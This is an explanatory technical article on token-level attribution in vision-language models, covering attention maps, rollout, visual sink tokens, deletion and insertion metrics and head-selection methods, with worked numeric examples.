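# Token-level attribution in vision-language models

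## How an image becomes tokens, and what attribution measures

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text, or a score for how well the two match. Given a photograph of a street and the question "What colour is the bus?", such a model might answer "The bus is red." Token-level attribution is an attempt to identify which parts of the photograph and which words of the question led to that answer. The model converts the image and text into lists of vectors called tokens, and an attribution method gives each token a number for how much it contributed. Attribution is mainly used to diagnose why a model gave a particular answer. A model can answer "red" because of the pixels on the bus or because buses in its training text were often red, and the answer is the same in both cases.

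*Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed studies from January 2020 to early 2024 that explain attention-based models, mostly models of language or of vision and language. The studies most often used attention maps as explanations, and the field had no consistent way of checking whether an explanation was right.

### From pixels to one sequence

Much of this research uses LLaVA-1.5, an open model with a simple design. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) and *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describe its parts. The model first pads the image to a square, resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. CLIP, a vision encoder trained to match images with captions, turns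 each patch into a vector. A small two-layer network, the projector, then converts each vector to the width that the language model works with, and the resulting vectors are the image tokens. In the version that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes, the projector converts 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers into 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers.

The question takes a shorter route. A tokenizer splits it into words and pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector for each one. These are the text tokens. The model then puts the two lists end to end:

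$$X = [\,p_1, \dots, p_{576},\; e_1, \dots, e_M\,]$$

Here each $p$ is an image token and each $e$ is one of the $M$ text tokens. The language model processes the whole sequence, predicts the next token, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. It needs little adjustment to do this with image tokens. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) trained only the projector, left the encoder and the language model frozen, and still got reasonable captions.

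Newer models mostly merge patches to keep the sequence short. Each token then covers a larger square of the image, and an attribution map over tokens can be no finer than those squares. Gemma 3 cuts an 896-pixel image into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 image tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), so each token covers a square 56 pixels wide. InternVL3.5 compresses each block of two by two patches into one token, which gives 256 tokens for a 448-pixel input, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). It can also split a large image into several tiles and add a small thumbnail of the whole, each with 256 tokens. LLaVA-NeXT instead encodes up to five views without merging patches, and *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) reports as many as 2,880 image tokens for one picture.

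Some recent models, including Qwen3-VL, feed image features into the language model both at the input and at deeper layers, a mechanism called DeepStack (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) tested which entry points matter by recolouring one object in a photograph and sending the altered version through only some of them. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of answers about the object changed when the later entry points carried the new colour, and 5% changed when the first one did. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, the first entry point changed 65–74% of answers and the later ones changed none. A method that edits only the input tokens may therefore leave the original image features intact at deeper layers, and whether those features affect the answer depends on the model.

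### Why an image token is not its patch

Tokens exchange information through self-attention. For each token, a layer computes three vectors by multiplying with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. Stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, they combine as follows:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

Row $i$ of $QK^{\top}$ contains scores for how well token $i$'s query matches each token's key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, keeps the scores moderate. The softmax turns the row into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for token $i$ is the weighted average of all the values. The mask $M$ (unrelated to the count above) is zero for token $i$ and everything before it, and minus infinity for everything after, which gives later tokens a weight of exactly zero. In LLaVA-1.5 the image comes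 first, so image tokens receive nothing from the question, while the question and the answer can use the whole image. The weights are often very uneven, and some image tokens, called visual sink tokens, receive a large share of attention whatever the question is.

The vision encoder uses the same operation without the mask, so every patch can take in information from every other patch before the language model receives anything. In *ResVision*, the AllSpark Team (2026) measured how much a patch's surroundings affect its vector in the encoder of Qwen3.8, where one token covers 32 by 32 pixels. They picked a target patch in each of 50 images and cropped the image around it to an eighth of its original width, leaving the patch's own pixels unchanged. Before the encoder's attention layers, the patch's vector stayed the same, with a cosine similarity of 1.000 to the original. After the full encoder,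 the similarity was 0.389, not far above the 0.264 that the team found between unrelated tokens.

A token's position is still evidence of what it encodes. Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced the tokens lying over an object, about 8% of the image, with an average image token. The share of objects that the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model named fell from 58% to 19%, whereas replacing a random 8% left it at 57%. Neo and colleagues found that some of the information sits just outside the object's outline. When they replaced only the object's own tokens, about 13 on average, the object dropped out of a third of the descriptions that had mentioned it. Also replacing the ring of adjacent tokens raised that to 72%, more than replacing a similar number of random tokens did. A high score on a token over a bus therefore means that information stored at that position mattered. Most of that information probably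 came from the bus, though some may have come from the area around it.

### The score, the target and the baseline

The most direct definition of an attribution score compares the model's confidence in its answer with and without a token. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, write it for text models as

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt without token } \mu)}$$

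If removing a word halves the probability of the answer, the word scores $\log 2$, about 0.69. A word that makes no difference scores zero, and one that made the answer less likely scores below zero. Many methods never compute this score, but it is a useful picture of what they are meant to estimate. Computing it requires choosing what to count as the answer and what to put in place of the missing token.

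The target is the quantity being explained. It can be the log-probability of one answer token, of a span, or of the whole response, and the choice changes what the attribution measures. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a caption about a cat perched on a banana tree. When the target is "cat" or "bananas", the method looks for the image regions that supported that word, and when it is the full sentence, the method looks for whatever supported the caption as a whole.

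Measuring any of these after a change to the input requires a trick called teacher forcing. Asked who painted a picture, LLaVA-1.5 answered Leonardo da Vinci when Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, showed it the original, and Vincent van Gogh when they showed it a fully blurred version. Two different sentences give no common number to compare. Teacher forcing feeds the model its own original answer, token by token, and reads off how probable it finds each token given the altered image and the original words so far:

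$$\log P(y \mid X') = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid X', y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $X'$ is the altered input and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens of the original answer. One pass through the network is enough for all $n$ tokens.

Suppose the four words of "The bus is red" have probabilities 0.95, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90 with the photograph, and 0.90, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.10 with a blurred copy. The probability of the target word, "red", falls from 0.90 to 0.10. The geometric mean over the whole sentence, a common choice for long answers, falls only from 0.95 to 0.54, because the other three words follow from grammar and the question. Xing and colleagues likewise found that blurring the image in real examples barely changed the probabilities of "painting", "was" and "by", or of the later pieces of "Leonardo" once the first piece was in place. They therefore explain only the tokens whose log-probability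 drops by more than a threshold.

A margin asks something else again. For a bus recoloured from red to blue, Du and colleagues use

$$\log P(\text{blue}) - \log P(\text{red})$$

and the same form works for "yes" against "no". Evidence that raises both words equally, such as anything that marks the question as being about colour, cancels out. What remains is the evidence for one answer over its rival. A margin also registers influence too weak to change the answer. In synthetic colour scenes, Du and colleagues degraded the image at the first entry and found that the later entries pushed the margin harder in all four models they tested, including cases where the degradation caused no errors.

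A network built for 576 image tokens cannot simply skip some of them, so a method has to replace the missing information with something, called the baseline input. Xing and colleagues use a blurred photograph. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the embedding of the padding token, which developers add to bring texts to equal length. The two object-removal experiments use the average image token. Shilpika and colleagues average over every word in the vocabulary, weighted by how likely each would be in that place.

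None of these baselines is neutral. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko point out in *RISE* (2018) that an image classifier can label an oval piece of photograph on a plain canvas as a balloon. Blurring avoids the sharp edge, but a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings. An attribution score is always relative to its baseline, so the same token can score differently against a grey square and a blur.

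The methods fall into three families, which need different access to the model. Attention methods treat the softmax weights as a record of where information came from, and need the model's internals. Gradient methods calculate how fast the target would change if a token's vector, or some value inside the network, changed slightly, and need the weights and a backward pass through them. Perturbation methods replace parts of the input with a baseline and record how the target changes, and need only output probabilities. Shilpika and colleagues note that these probabilities are easy to get from a model running locally, as opposed to one behind a chatbot or a vendor's interface.

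### What makes a ranking good

An attribution map that highlights the bus can look right without reflecting what the model used. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did, and argue that confusing the two is dangerous. In an example from Petsiuk and colleagues, a classifier labels a photograph "car" partly because of the road. A map that highlights the road is faithful, but it scores poorly when compared with a box that people drew around the car. Xing and colleagues found cases where a vision-language model answered correctly but its answer depended on irrelevant regions.

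Tests of faithfulness therefore rerun the model on changed inputs. The two most common come from Petsiuk and colleagues. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the answer's probability as regions are removed in order of attribution, highest first. Lower is better, because a good ranking makes the probability fall quickly. The insertion score is computed the same way, but while restoring regions in that order to an empty or blurred image, so higher is better.

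The earlier street photograph can be divided into three regions: bus, street and sky. The probability of "red" is 0.90 with the full image and 0.10 with all three regions removed.

| Order of deletion | Full image | One gone | Two gone | All gone | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus, street, sky | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Sky, street, bus | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.65 |

Each step covers a third of the image, and the area under a step is its width times the average of the probabilities at its two ends. The first order gives (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15) / 3, or about 0.37, and the second gives (0.875 + 0.725 + 0.35) / 3, or 0.65. A method that ranks the bus first gets the lower score, which is better. If the baseline stays the same, reading the second row backwards gives the insertion curve for that ranking: 0.10 with nothing, 0.60 with the bus alone, 0.85 with the street added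 and 0.90 with everything, for an insertion score of 0.65. Any flaw in the baseline affects both the deletion and insertion scores.

The same numbers separate necessity from sufficiency. A region is necessary to the extent that removing it breaks the answer, and sufficient to the extent that it produces the answer alone. Chen and colleagues turn this into an objective for a set of regions $S$ out of all regions $V$. For a single target token it is

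$$F(S) = P(\text{answer} \mid S) + \bigl(1 - P(\text{answer} \mid V \setminus S)\bigr)$$

where $V \setminus S$ means everything except $S$. The bus gets 0.60 for what it does alone and 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 for what its absence does, a total of 1.20. The sky gets 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35.

In this example the two halves agree, but they disagree when the image input holds the same evidence twice. This happens by design in InternVL3.5, which encodes an image both as tiles and as a thumbnail. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues had the model list the objects in a picture, removing an object's tokens from the thumbnail lowered accuracy by 9.5 percentage points, removing them from the tiles lowered it by 6.6, and removing them from both lowered it by 50. A method that deletes one view at a time would rate each as minor, although the object's tokens were close to indispensable.

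### What changes when there are two kinds of input

Researchers applied attribution to text models and image classifiers before they applied it to vision-language models, and some of the earlier practices do not carry over well.

One reason is that a question of a dozen words sits next to 576 image tokens, or 2,880, and the evidence for an object spreads over many of them. Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced a random third of the image in the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model, and its accuracy in naming objects fell by less than 3 points. Removing one image token at a time will usually have almost no effect, while removing one word can change the question. Perturbation methods therefore often work on larger regions. Chen and colleagues, for instance, first group pixels into patches of similar colour and texture.

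Image and text tokens also differ in scale. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, measured the average length of the vectors as they enter the language model:

| Model | Image tokens | Text tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.96 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 56.88 | 0.86 |
| KimiVL | 4.78 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.1V | 4.58 | 0.80 |

Any score that depends on vector length is hard to compare across a gap like that. The baselines also differ, since a blurred patch and a padding token remove information in different ways and to different degrees. The problem is especially serious in a joint ranking, which lists image and text tokens together. Yuan and colleagues found that existing methods pushed image tokens far down such lists. In one case, a model correctly counted two dogs, but the top ten tokens under two of those methods included no image patches. Option letters, punctuation and words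 from the question took up much of the ranking.

Finally, the image may not have affected the answer. A language prior is what the model would answer from the text alone, and its strength varies widely with the questions. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored 57–94% with the image and 49–60% without it, though part of the score without the image is luck because the questions came with answer options. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Gemma4-31B scored 100% without the image on a multiple-choice task with a fixed layout, while removing the image lowered scores by up to 60 points on other tasks. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that accuracy fell from 40–69% to 5–9% without the image.

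A heat map rescaled to its own maximum has a brightest patch in every one of these cases, even when the model would have given the same answer to a blank image. Comparing the answer's probability with and without the image is a useful check before reading the map, but Chen and colleagues argue that it can miss a large effect. When they plot the probability as regions of the image are restored, it sometimes rises and then falls back to where it started. They therefore add up how far the probability is above its minimum along the whole curve, and treat a token as driven by the language prior only if that total is small.

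## Attention maps and the image tokens that absorb attention

An attention map requires the least computation of any form of attribution, because the model already computes the softmax weights when it answers. The map treats those weights as scores. If the position that produced "red" gave large weights to the image tokens covering the bus, the map is bright there.

### From weights to a picture

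Each token has its own row of attention weights, and a map displays the row of one token, called the query token. A language model predicts each word from the position before it, so the map for "red" in "The bus is red" comes from the row for "is". Some studies instead average the rows of all the words in the question or in the answer.

Every layer also has many attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights side by side. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and so produces 1,024 different maps for a single word. The usual way to get one picture is to average them. For query token $i$ and image token $j$, with $L$ layers and $H$ heads, the score is

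$$m_j = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{l,h}_{i,j}$$

where $A^{l,h}_{i,j}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives token $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. Software then arranges the 576 scores on the 24-by-24 grid, stretches the grid over the photograph and usually rescales the scores to add up to 1. The rescaling hides how much attention the image received in total. A word that gave the image 5% of its attention can produce the same picture as a word that gave it 60%.

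Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, tracked that total through the answer. They asked models to name the fruit in a photograph and then solve an unrelated arithmetic puzzle. Attention to the image peaked when the models named the fruit, and attention to the puzzle peaked when they produced the number. The raw weights were harder to interpret. In one example, the first token of the sequence, a marker with no useful content, received about 30% of the attention. The researchers therefore subtracted each part's average over all steps and examples, leaving only the changes.

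To check that these peaks mattered, Gupta and colleagues used attention blocking, which sets chosen attention weights to zero and lets the model continue. The simplest version, which they call lazy blocking, stops only the current token from attending to the image. That token can still get image information from earlier tokens, which may already have attended to the image. Total blocking stops every token after the image from attending to it. Blocking the image at the moment of the peak badly disrupted the answers. Some models' answers relied on language priors or stated that there was nothing to see, while stronger models sometimes recovered later in the answer.

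### Attention rollout

The same leak affects attention maps. A row of weights shows only what a token took directly from the image in that layer, and misses whatever arrived through other tokens. Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed in 2020, also counts the indirect routes. It first averages the heads of each layer into one matrix $A^l$. Because a layer adds its output to the vector that a token already has, rollout mixes $A^l$ equally with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the part that carries over unchanged. It then multiplies the layers together:

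$$\tilde{A}^{l} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A^{l} + I\right), \qquad R = \tilde{A}^{L}\,\tilde{A}^{L-1}\cdots\tilde{A}^{1}$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ adds up every path from input token $j$ to token $i$ in the last layer.

This example uses a model with two layers and three tokens: a bus patch, the word "colour" and the final position, which produces the answer. The rows below show how each token divides its attention.

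| Row | Bus patch | "colour" | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, bus patch | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, "colour" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Layer 1, final position | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Layer 2, final position | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The final position gives the patch a weight of 0.1 in both layers, so the averaged map gives the patch 0.1. After mixing with the identity matrix, the last row becomes 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60, and the patch's rollout score is

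$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.35 \times 0.4 + 0.60 \times 0.05 = 0.22$$

Of this, 0.14 arrived through the word "colour", which had taken in the patch one layer earlier.

In a deep language model, this multiplication can move almost all of the attribution to the first token. That token can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. Suppose every other token gives the first token 70% of its attention in each layer. After mixing, each layer moves 35% of what remains to the first token, and after 32 layers about one millionth is left for all other tokens together. Dropping the first token and rescaling makes the map visible again, but rollout still treats large weights as large contributions, even when they carry very little information.

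### Weight is not contribution

Because each weight $\alpha_{ij}$ multiplies a value vector $v_j$, what token $j$ adds to token $i$ depends on both:

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij} v_j \rVert = \alpha_{ij}\,\lVert v_j \rVert$$

A token with an attention weight of 0.5 and a value vector of length 0.02 adds a vector of length 0.01. A token with a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 1 adds a vector of length 0.05. The first token is ten times brighter on the attention map but contributes a fifth as much.

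*See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured this quantity in LLaVA-1.5-7B, after also applying the matrix that converts a head's output back to the model's full width. Image tokens with persistently high attention contributed much less than other image tokens.

The length of a token's contribution vector is a better guide to the token's effect on the answer than its attention weight alone, but it does not measure that effect directly. Vectors from other tokens may cancel the contribution or already supply the same direction, and later layers may not use it.

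### Visual sinks as extreme values

The tokens that Kang and colleagues measured stood out because their positions stayed the same for every word. In a picture of a table, the maps for "knife" and "cup" each highlighted the right object, but both also highlighted the same unrelated patches. Most such patches were in the background.

Language models were already known to do something similar with text, giving a large share of attention to a few tokens with little meaning, typically the first one. Researchers call these tokens text sinks. A common explanation is that softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head has to distribute all of its attention even when no token is relevant.

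Kang and colleagues found that the persistent image tokens shared an internal signature with the text sink. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, both had extreme values in two fixed positions of their hidden state, the vector that a token carries between layers. The positions are numbers 1415 and 2533, and they come from the underlying language model, LLaMA-2. The researchers score a hidden state $x$ with $D$ entries as

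$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \{1415,\,2533\}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} x_k^2}}$$

and call an image token a visual sink if the score is at least 20, meaning that one of the two entries is at least 20 times the typical size of an entry.

They then blocked the text tokens from attending to the sinks. Performance barely changed, whereas blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered it substantially. Because the sinks' attention seemed unnecessary, they moved 60% of it to other image tokens in heads that focus on the image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this raised accuracy on POPE, a test of whether models report objects that are not there, from 84.8% to 85.9%, and the score on MM-Vet, a broader test, from 31.1 to 33.7. When they redistributed attention in every head, the model could no longer produce answers and scored zero.

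### Sinks from the vision encoder

Seven months later, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) argued in *To Sink or Not to Sink* that there are two kinds of visual sink. One arises inside the language model, as Kang and colleagues had described, and the other is already present in the vision encoder's output. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, most vectors from the encoder have a length below 60, but three to five per image exceed 100, and the language model gives these about seven times as much attention as the rest. Inside the language model, these longer vectors have extreme values in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263, which are different from the two dimensions that Kang and colleagues used.

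The encoder's sinks seem to contain a summary of the image. Luo and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to recover facts about a picture from the average of its sink vectors, and compared them with classifiers that used the average of five random other tokens. With the CLIP encoder, accuracy was as follows:

| Property | Encoder sinks | Other tokens | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of the main object | 86.5% | 51.2% | 10% |
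| Brightness level | 65.3% | 36.1% | 25% |
| Number of objects | 55.5% | 44.7% | 25% |
| Quadrant containing the object | 31.0% | 29.5% | 25% |

The sinks did best on properties of the whole picture and hardly better than chance on the object's location. The comparison makes them look somewhat better than they are, because five random patches may miss the object.

The researchers also ran the model on 600 questions with only the encoder's sinks as visual input, and then with only the other tokens. The sinks alone did well on questions about the whole scene in simple images, while removing them helped on questions about details in complex images. This matters for attribution because an encoder sink over a blank wall may have affected the answer through information about a cat elsewhere in the picture. A map that highlights the wall would then be faithful to the model's computation but point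 to the wrong part of the picture.

### Sinks as copies of the text sink's key

A year after that, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, looked for a signature that holds across models. They studied ten models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL, Gemma-4 and Pixtral families on V*, a set of questions about small objects in large photographs, each with a box around the object. They defined a visual sink as an image token outside the box that receives at least 100 times an equal share of the attention on the image. With about 3,300 image tokens per photograph in Qwen3-VL, that is at least 3% of the attention on the image.

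Sinks were strong in seven of the ten models. In Qwen3-VL-8B, about four tokens per image held 66% of the image's attention at the layer where sinks were strongest, and in Pixtral-12B a single token held 76%. The language model seems largely to determine whether sinks appear. Sinks held 2% of the image's attention in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B, which have the same vision encoder but different language models.

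What the sinks had in common was the direction of their keys. The text sink's key matches nearly every query, so an image token with a similar key also receives attention whatever the question is. Zhang and colleagues measure the similarity after subtracting the average image key $\bar{k}$, which removes what all image keys share:

$$c_j = \frac{\langle k_j - \bar{k},\; k_{t} - \bar{k}\rangle}{\lVert k_j - \bar{k}\rVert\,\lVert k_{t} - \bar{k}\rVert}$$

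Here $k_j$ is the image token's key and $k_t$ is the text sink's key. In all seven models, a randomly chosen sink scored higher on this measure than a randomly chosen non-sink token at least 99% of the time. The norm of the hidden state, a rough version of the earlier signature, distinguished sinks in the Qwen3-based models and Pixtral but failed in Gemma-4.

Two experiments on the four models with strong sinks and ordinary full attention showed that the direction causes the sinks to attract attention. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing it from the sinks' keys cut the sinks' share of the image's attention from 68% to zero, while removing a random direction left it at 66%. Giving eight random image tokens the text sink's key raised their share from almost zero to 91–97% in the four models.

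### Editing the keys

Zhang and colleagues turned this into a way of cleaning attention maps. At each layer, they select image tokens whose similarity $c_j$ exceeds 0.5, and skip the layer if more than 2% of the image tokens qualify. With $\hat{u}$ as the direction of the text sink's key, they then change each selected key:

$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \left(\langle k_j, \hat{u}\rangle - \operatorname{median}_{j'}\langle k_{j'}, \hat{u}\rangle\right)\hat{u}$$

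If a sink's key extends 8 units along $\hat{u}$ and the median image key extends 1, the edit subtracts 7 units along $\hat{u}$ from the sink's key. This removes the excess that attracts attention and leaves the token's value vector and the rest of its key unchanged.

| Model | Most-attended token in the object's box | Accuracy | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% → 47% | 73% → 73% | 99% |
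| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% → 41% | 73% → 73% | 98% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0% → 72% | 71% → 68% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 0% → 16% | 50% → 50% | 97% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 28% → 23% | 68% → 61% | 81% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1% → 0% | 68% → 65% | 85% |

In the first four models, the edit greatly changed the attention map but hardly changed the answers. The object gained no attention, because the freed attention went back to the text sink. The object ranked highest in the new map because the image sinks no longer outranked it. The answers changed little because the image sinks had contributed little to the attention output. They held 29–77% of the image's attention but accounted for only 3–16% of the output's length.

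The edit lowered accuracy on Qwen3-VL-2B, which has weak sinks. It created a new concentration of attention at an early layer. Limiting the edit to the upper three quarters of the layers restored accuracy to about its original level.

Deleting the brightest tokens from the finished map is simpler than the key edit but worked less well. Over the upper half of Qwen3-VL-8B's layers, the most-attended remaining token was in the box for 20% of images after every token above the 100-fold cut was deleted, compared with 45% after the key edit. In InternVL3-8B, which has almost no sinks, 85% of the tokens above the cut were on the object, so deleting them removed the correct evidence.

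Choosing a different layer can help as much as removing the sinks. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the brightest token in the unedited map was never on the object at the layer with the strongest sinks, but it was on the object for 80% of images at the best layer. The best layer is hard to pick without already knowing where the object is. The sinks in this model appear from about halfway through the layers onwards, so averaging over all layers mixes informative maps with maps dominated by sinks.

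Cleaning the attention map also made it more reliable for choosing where to zoom in. When Qwen3-VL-8B became uncertain partway through its reasoning on V*, Zhang and colleagues gave it a close-up of the most-attended region. The close-up missed the object 78% of the time with the raw map and 10% of the time with the cleaned one.

### The Gemma-4 exception

Most layers in Gemma-4 use a sliding window, so a token can attend only to a limited number of tokens before it. When a long run of image tokens separates the text sink from the question, the question tokens can't attend to the sink in these layers. A few image tokens act as sinks instead and receive 63–81% of the attention that goes to the image.

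When Zhang and colleagues shrank the image so that the whole prompt fit in the window, 37–49% of the question's attention moved to the text before the image. Attention to the strongest image token fell to between a fifth and a third of its original level. The smaller image was also coarser, so the shorter distance may not explain the whole change.

Gemma-4's sinks have value vectors of ordinary size. Their contribution was at least as long as the layer's whole attention output, which is possible because other tokens' contributions partly cancel it. Subtracting the sinks' contribution greatly changed the output's direction, so the model uses these tokens.

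The key edit is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. It changed 15% of Gemma-4-12B's answers on V*, but it did not clear the map, so it was not a clean removal. On a second set of large photographs, the model's output probabilities barely changed after the edit, and the researchers had no explanation for the difference.

### Where the three accounts conflict

Kang and colleagues treat visual sinks as nearly useless, while Luo and colleagues find a summary of the image in some of them. Much of this conflict comes from different definitions of a sink. Kang and colleagues selected tokens with extreme values at the language model's two positions, but the encoder's sinks have their extreme values at other positions, so the blocking experiment by Kang and colleagues probably did not block most encoder sinks. The experiment also stopped only text tokens from attending to the sinks, so later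 image tokens could still have picked up information from the sinks and passed it on.

The studies also disagree about whether moving attention from the sinks to the rest of the image helps. Kang and colleagues reported gains in six models, while Zhang and colleagues tested a version of the idea on Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B and found none. In Qwen3-VL-8B, attention to the queried object rose to as much as 2.6 times its earlier level, but accuracy stayed flat. Zhang and colleagues used newer models and a simpler rule for selecting heads, so their test was not an exact replication. Luo and colleagues suggest that the original gains may mix the effects of the two kinds of sink. For instance, some of the moved attention could have gone to the encoder's summary tokens.

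The hardest disagreement to settle is whether sinks carry information that the model needs. The most direct evidence that they do not comes from Zhang and colleagues, who changed the sinks' keys in four models and found that the answers stayed the same. But they measured this on questions about fine detail, where Luo and colleagues also find the encoder's sinks unhelpful. The missing test would change the sinks' keys on questions about whole scenes, with the encoder's sinks marked separately.

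### Attention and correct answers

People often take a sharp attention map as a sign that the model knows what it is doing. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They averaged the weights over heads and answer words, and described each map in two ways. One was the number of separate bright regions. The other was entropy, which measures how widely the attention spreads:

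$$H = -\sum_{s} m_s \log m_s$$

Entropy is zero when one patch gets all the attention and highest when every patch gets the same amount. For 576 patches, the maximum is $\log 576$, or about 6.36.

Neither measure predicted whether the answer was right. Over 3,090 examples, the correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the number of regions and −0.012 for entropy, and both confidence intervals stayed within 0.05 of zero. A classifier trained on attention features from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 did somewhat better, ranking a correct answer above a wrong one 72.5% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier that used a single hidden state reached 95.6%.

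Visual sinks may partly explain the near-zero correlations. A map counts as sharp when two background patches hold most of the attention, regardless of how the model interpreted the rest of the image. A more basic problem is that correctness differs from faithfulness. If a model answers wrongly because it relied on the wrong object, a faithful map will be sharp and will highlight that object. The correlations are good evidence against using sharpness as a measure of confidence, but they do not show that the highlighted patches were irrelevant.

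Other results in the same study suggest that the patches did matter. When Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of patches that received the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma. By comparison, Schaumlöffel and colleagues found a loss of under 3 points after replacing a random third of the image. The tasks differ, but the most-attended patches seem to be more important than average.

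### Choosing the heads

Averaging attention over 1,024 heads gives a head that locates the object the same weight as one that mostly attends to sinks. Zhang and colleagues found that these tend to be different heads. The heads that gave most of their image attention to sinks gave the object less than an equal share, while the others gave it 10 to 30 times an equal share.

Kang and colleagues select heads using only the attention weights. They discard heads that give the image less than 20% of their attention, then keep those that give most of their image attention to non-sink tokens. The selected heads focus on the image, but they may not have affected the word in question.

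Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, rank heads by their estimated effect on a particular word. The direct method would be to block each head's attention to the image and measure how far the word's score falls, where the score is the model's raw output before the final softmax, computed early from that head's own layer. Doing this 1,024 times per word is too slow, so they approximate it:

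$$\Delta \approx \frac{\sum_{j \in R} A_j\,(G_j - \bar{G})}{1 - \sum_{j \in R} A_j}$$

$R$ is the set of blocked image tokens, and $A_j$ is the head's attention weight on token $j$. $G_j$ is the gradient of the word's score with respect to that weight, and $\bar{G}$ is the average gradient over all tokens, weighted by attention. The subtraction and the denominator account for the softmax, which redistributes the blocked attention among the remaining tokens.

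Suppose a head gives 0.2 of its attention to the bus, 0.3 to the sky and 0.5 to the text, with gradients of 4, 0 and 1. The attention-weighted average gradient is 0.8 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.3. Blocking the bus lowers the score by 0.2 × (4 − 1.3) / 0.8, or about 0.68. For the sky, the same formula gives 0.3 × (0 − 1.3) / 0.7, or about −0.56, so blocking it would raise the score. The sky is brighter than the bus on this head's attention map, even though attention to the sky lowers the score.

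The method counts only image tokens with a positive effect, ranks all the heads and cuts the list where the scores level off. For the word "sheep" in one LLaVA-1.5 caption, it kept 71 of the 1,024 heads. Across six models, blocking the selected heads affected the word more than blocking heads chosen by any of five other criteria.

Wahba and colleagues also compared their finished maps with plain attention maps. They deleted the highest-ranked pixels first and measured the average fall in the answer's log-probability. A larger fall is better, whereas a lower value is better for the deletion score described earlier.

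| Model | Object names: attention | Object names: WISH | Questions: attention | Questions: WISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.18 | 1.03 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.31 | 0.68 | 1.09 | 1.11 |

Plain attention did much worse at explaining object names in two of these models, but came close on questions about images. In one of the other three models, it was slightly ahead on questions, with 0.71 against 0.70. The WISH maps also use gradients instead of raw weights, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of choosing heads.

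Training can produce attention maps that locate the evidence much more precisely. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (Zhu, Cheng and Zhao, 2026) adds a small module called a visual grounder to Qwen3-VL-8B, which looks up parts of the image as the model reasons. Training rewarded the module when its attention matched a map from another vision-language model and the final answer was correct. Masking the regions that received the most attention lowered accuracy on V* by 47.3 points, from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking the same number of random regions lowered it by 6.1 points.

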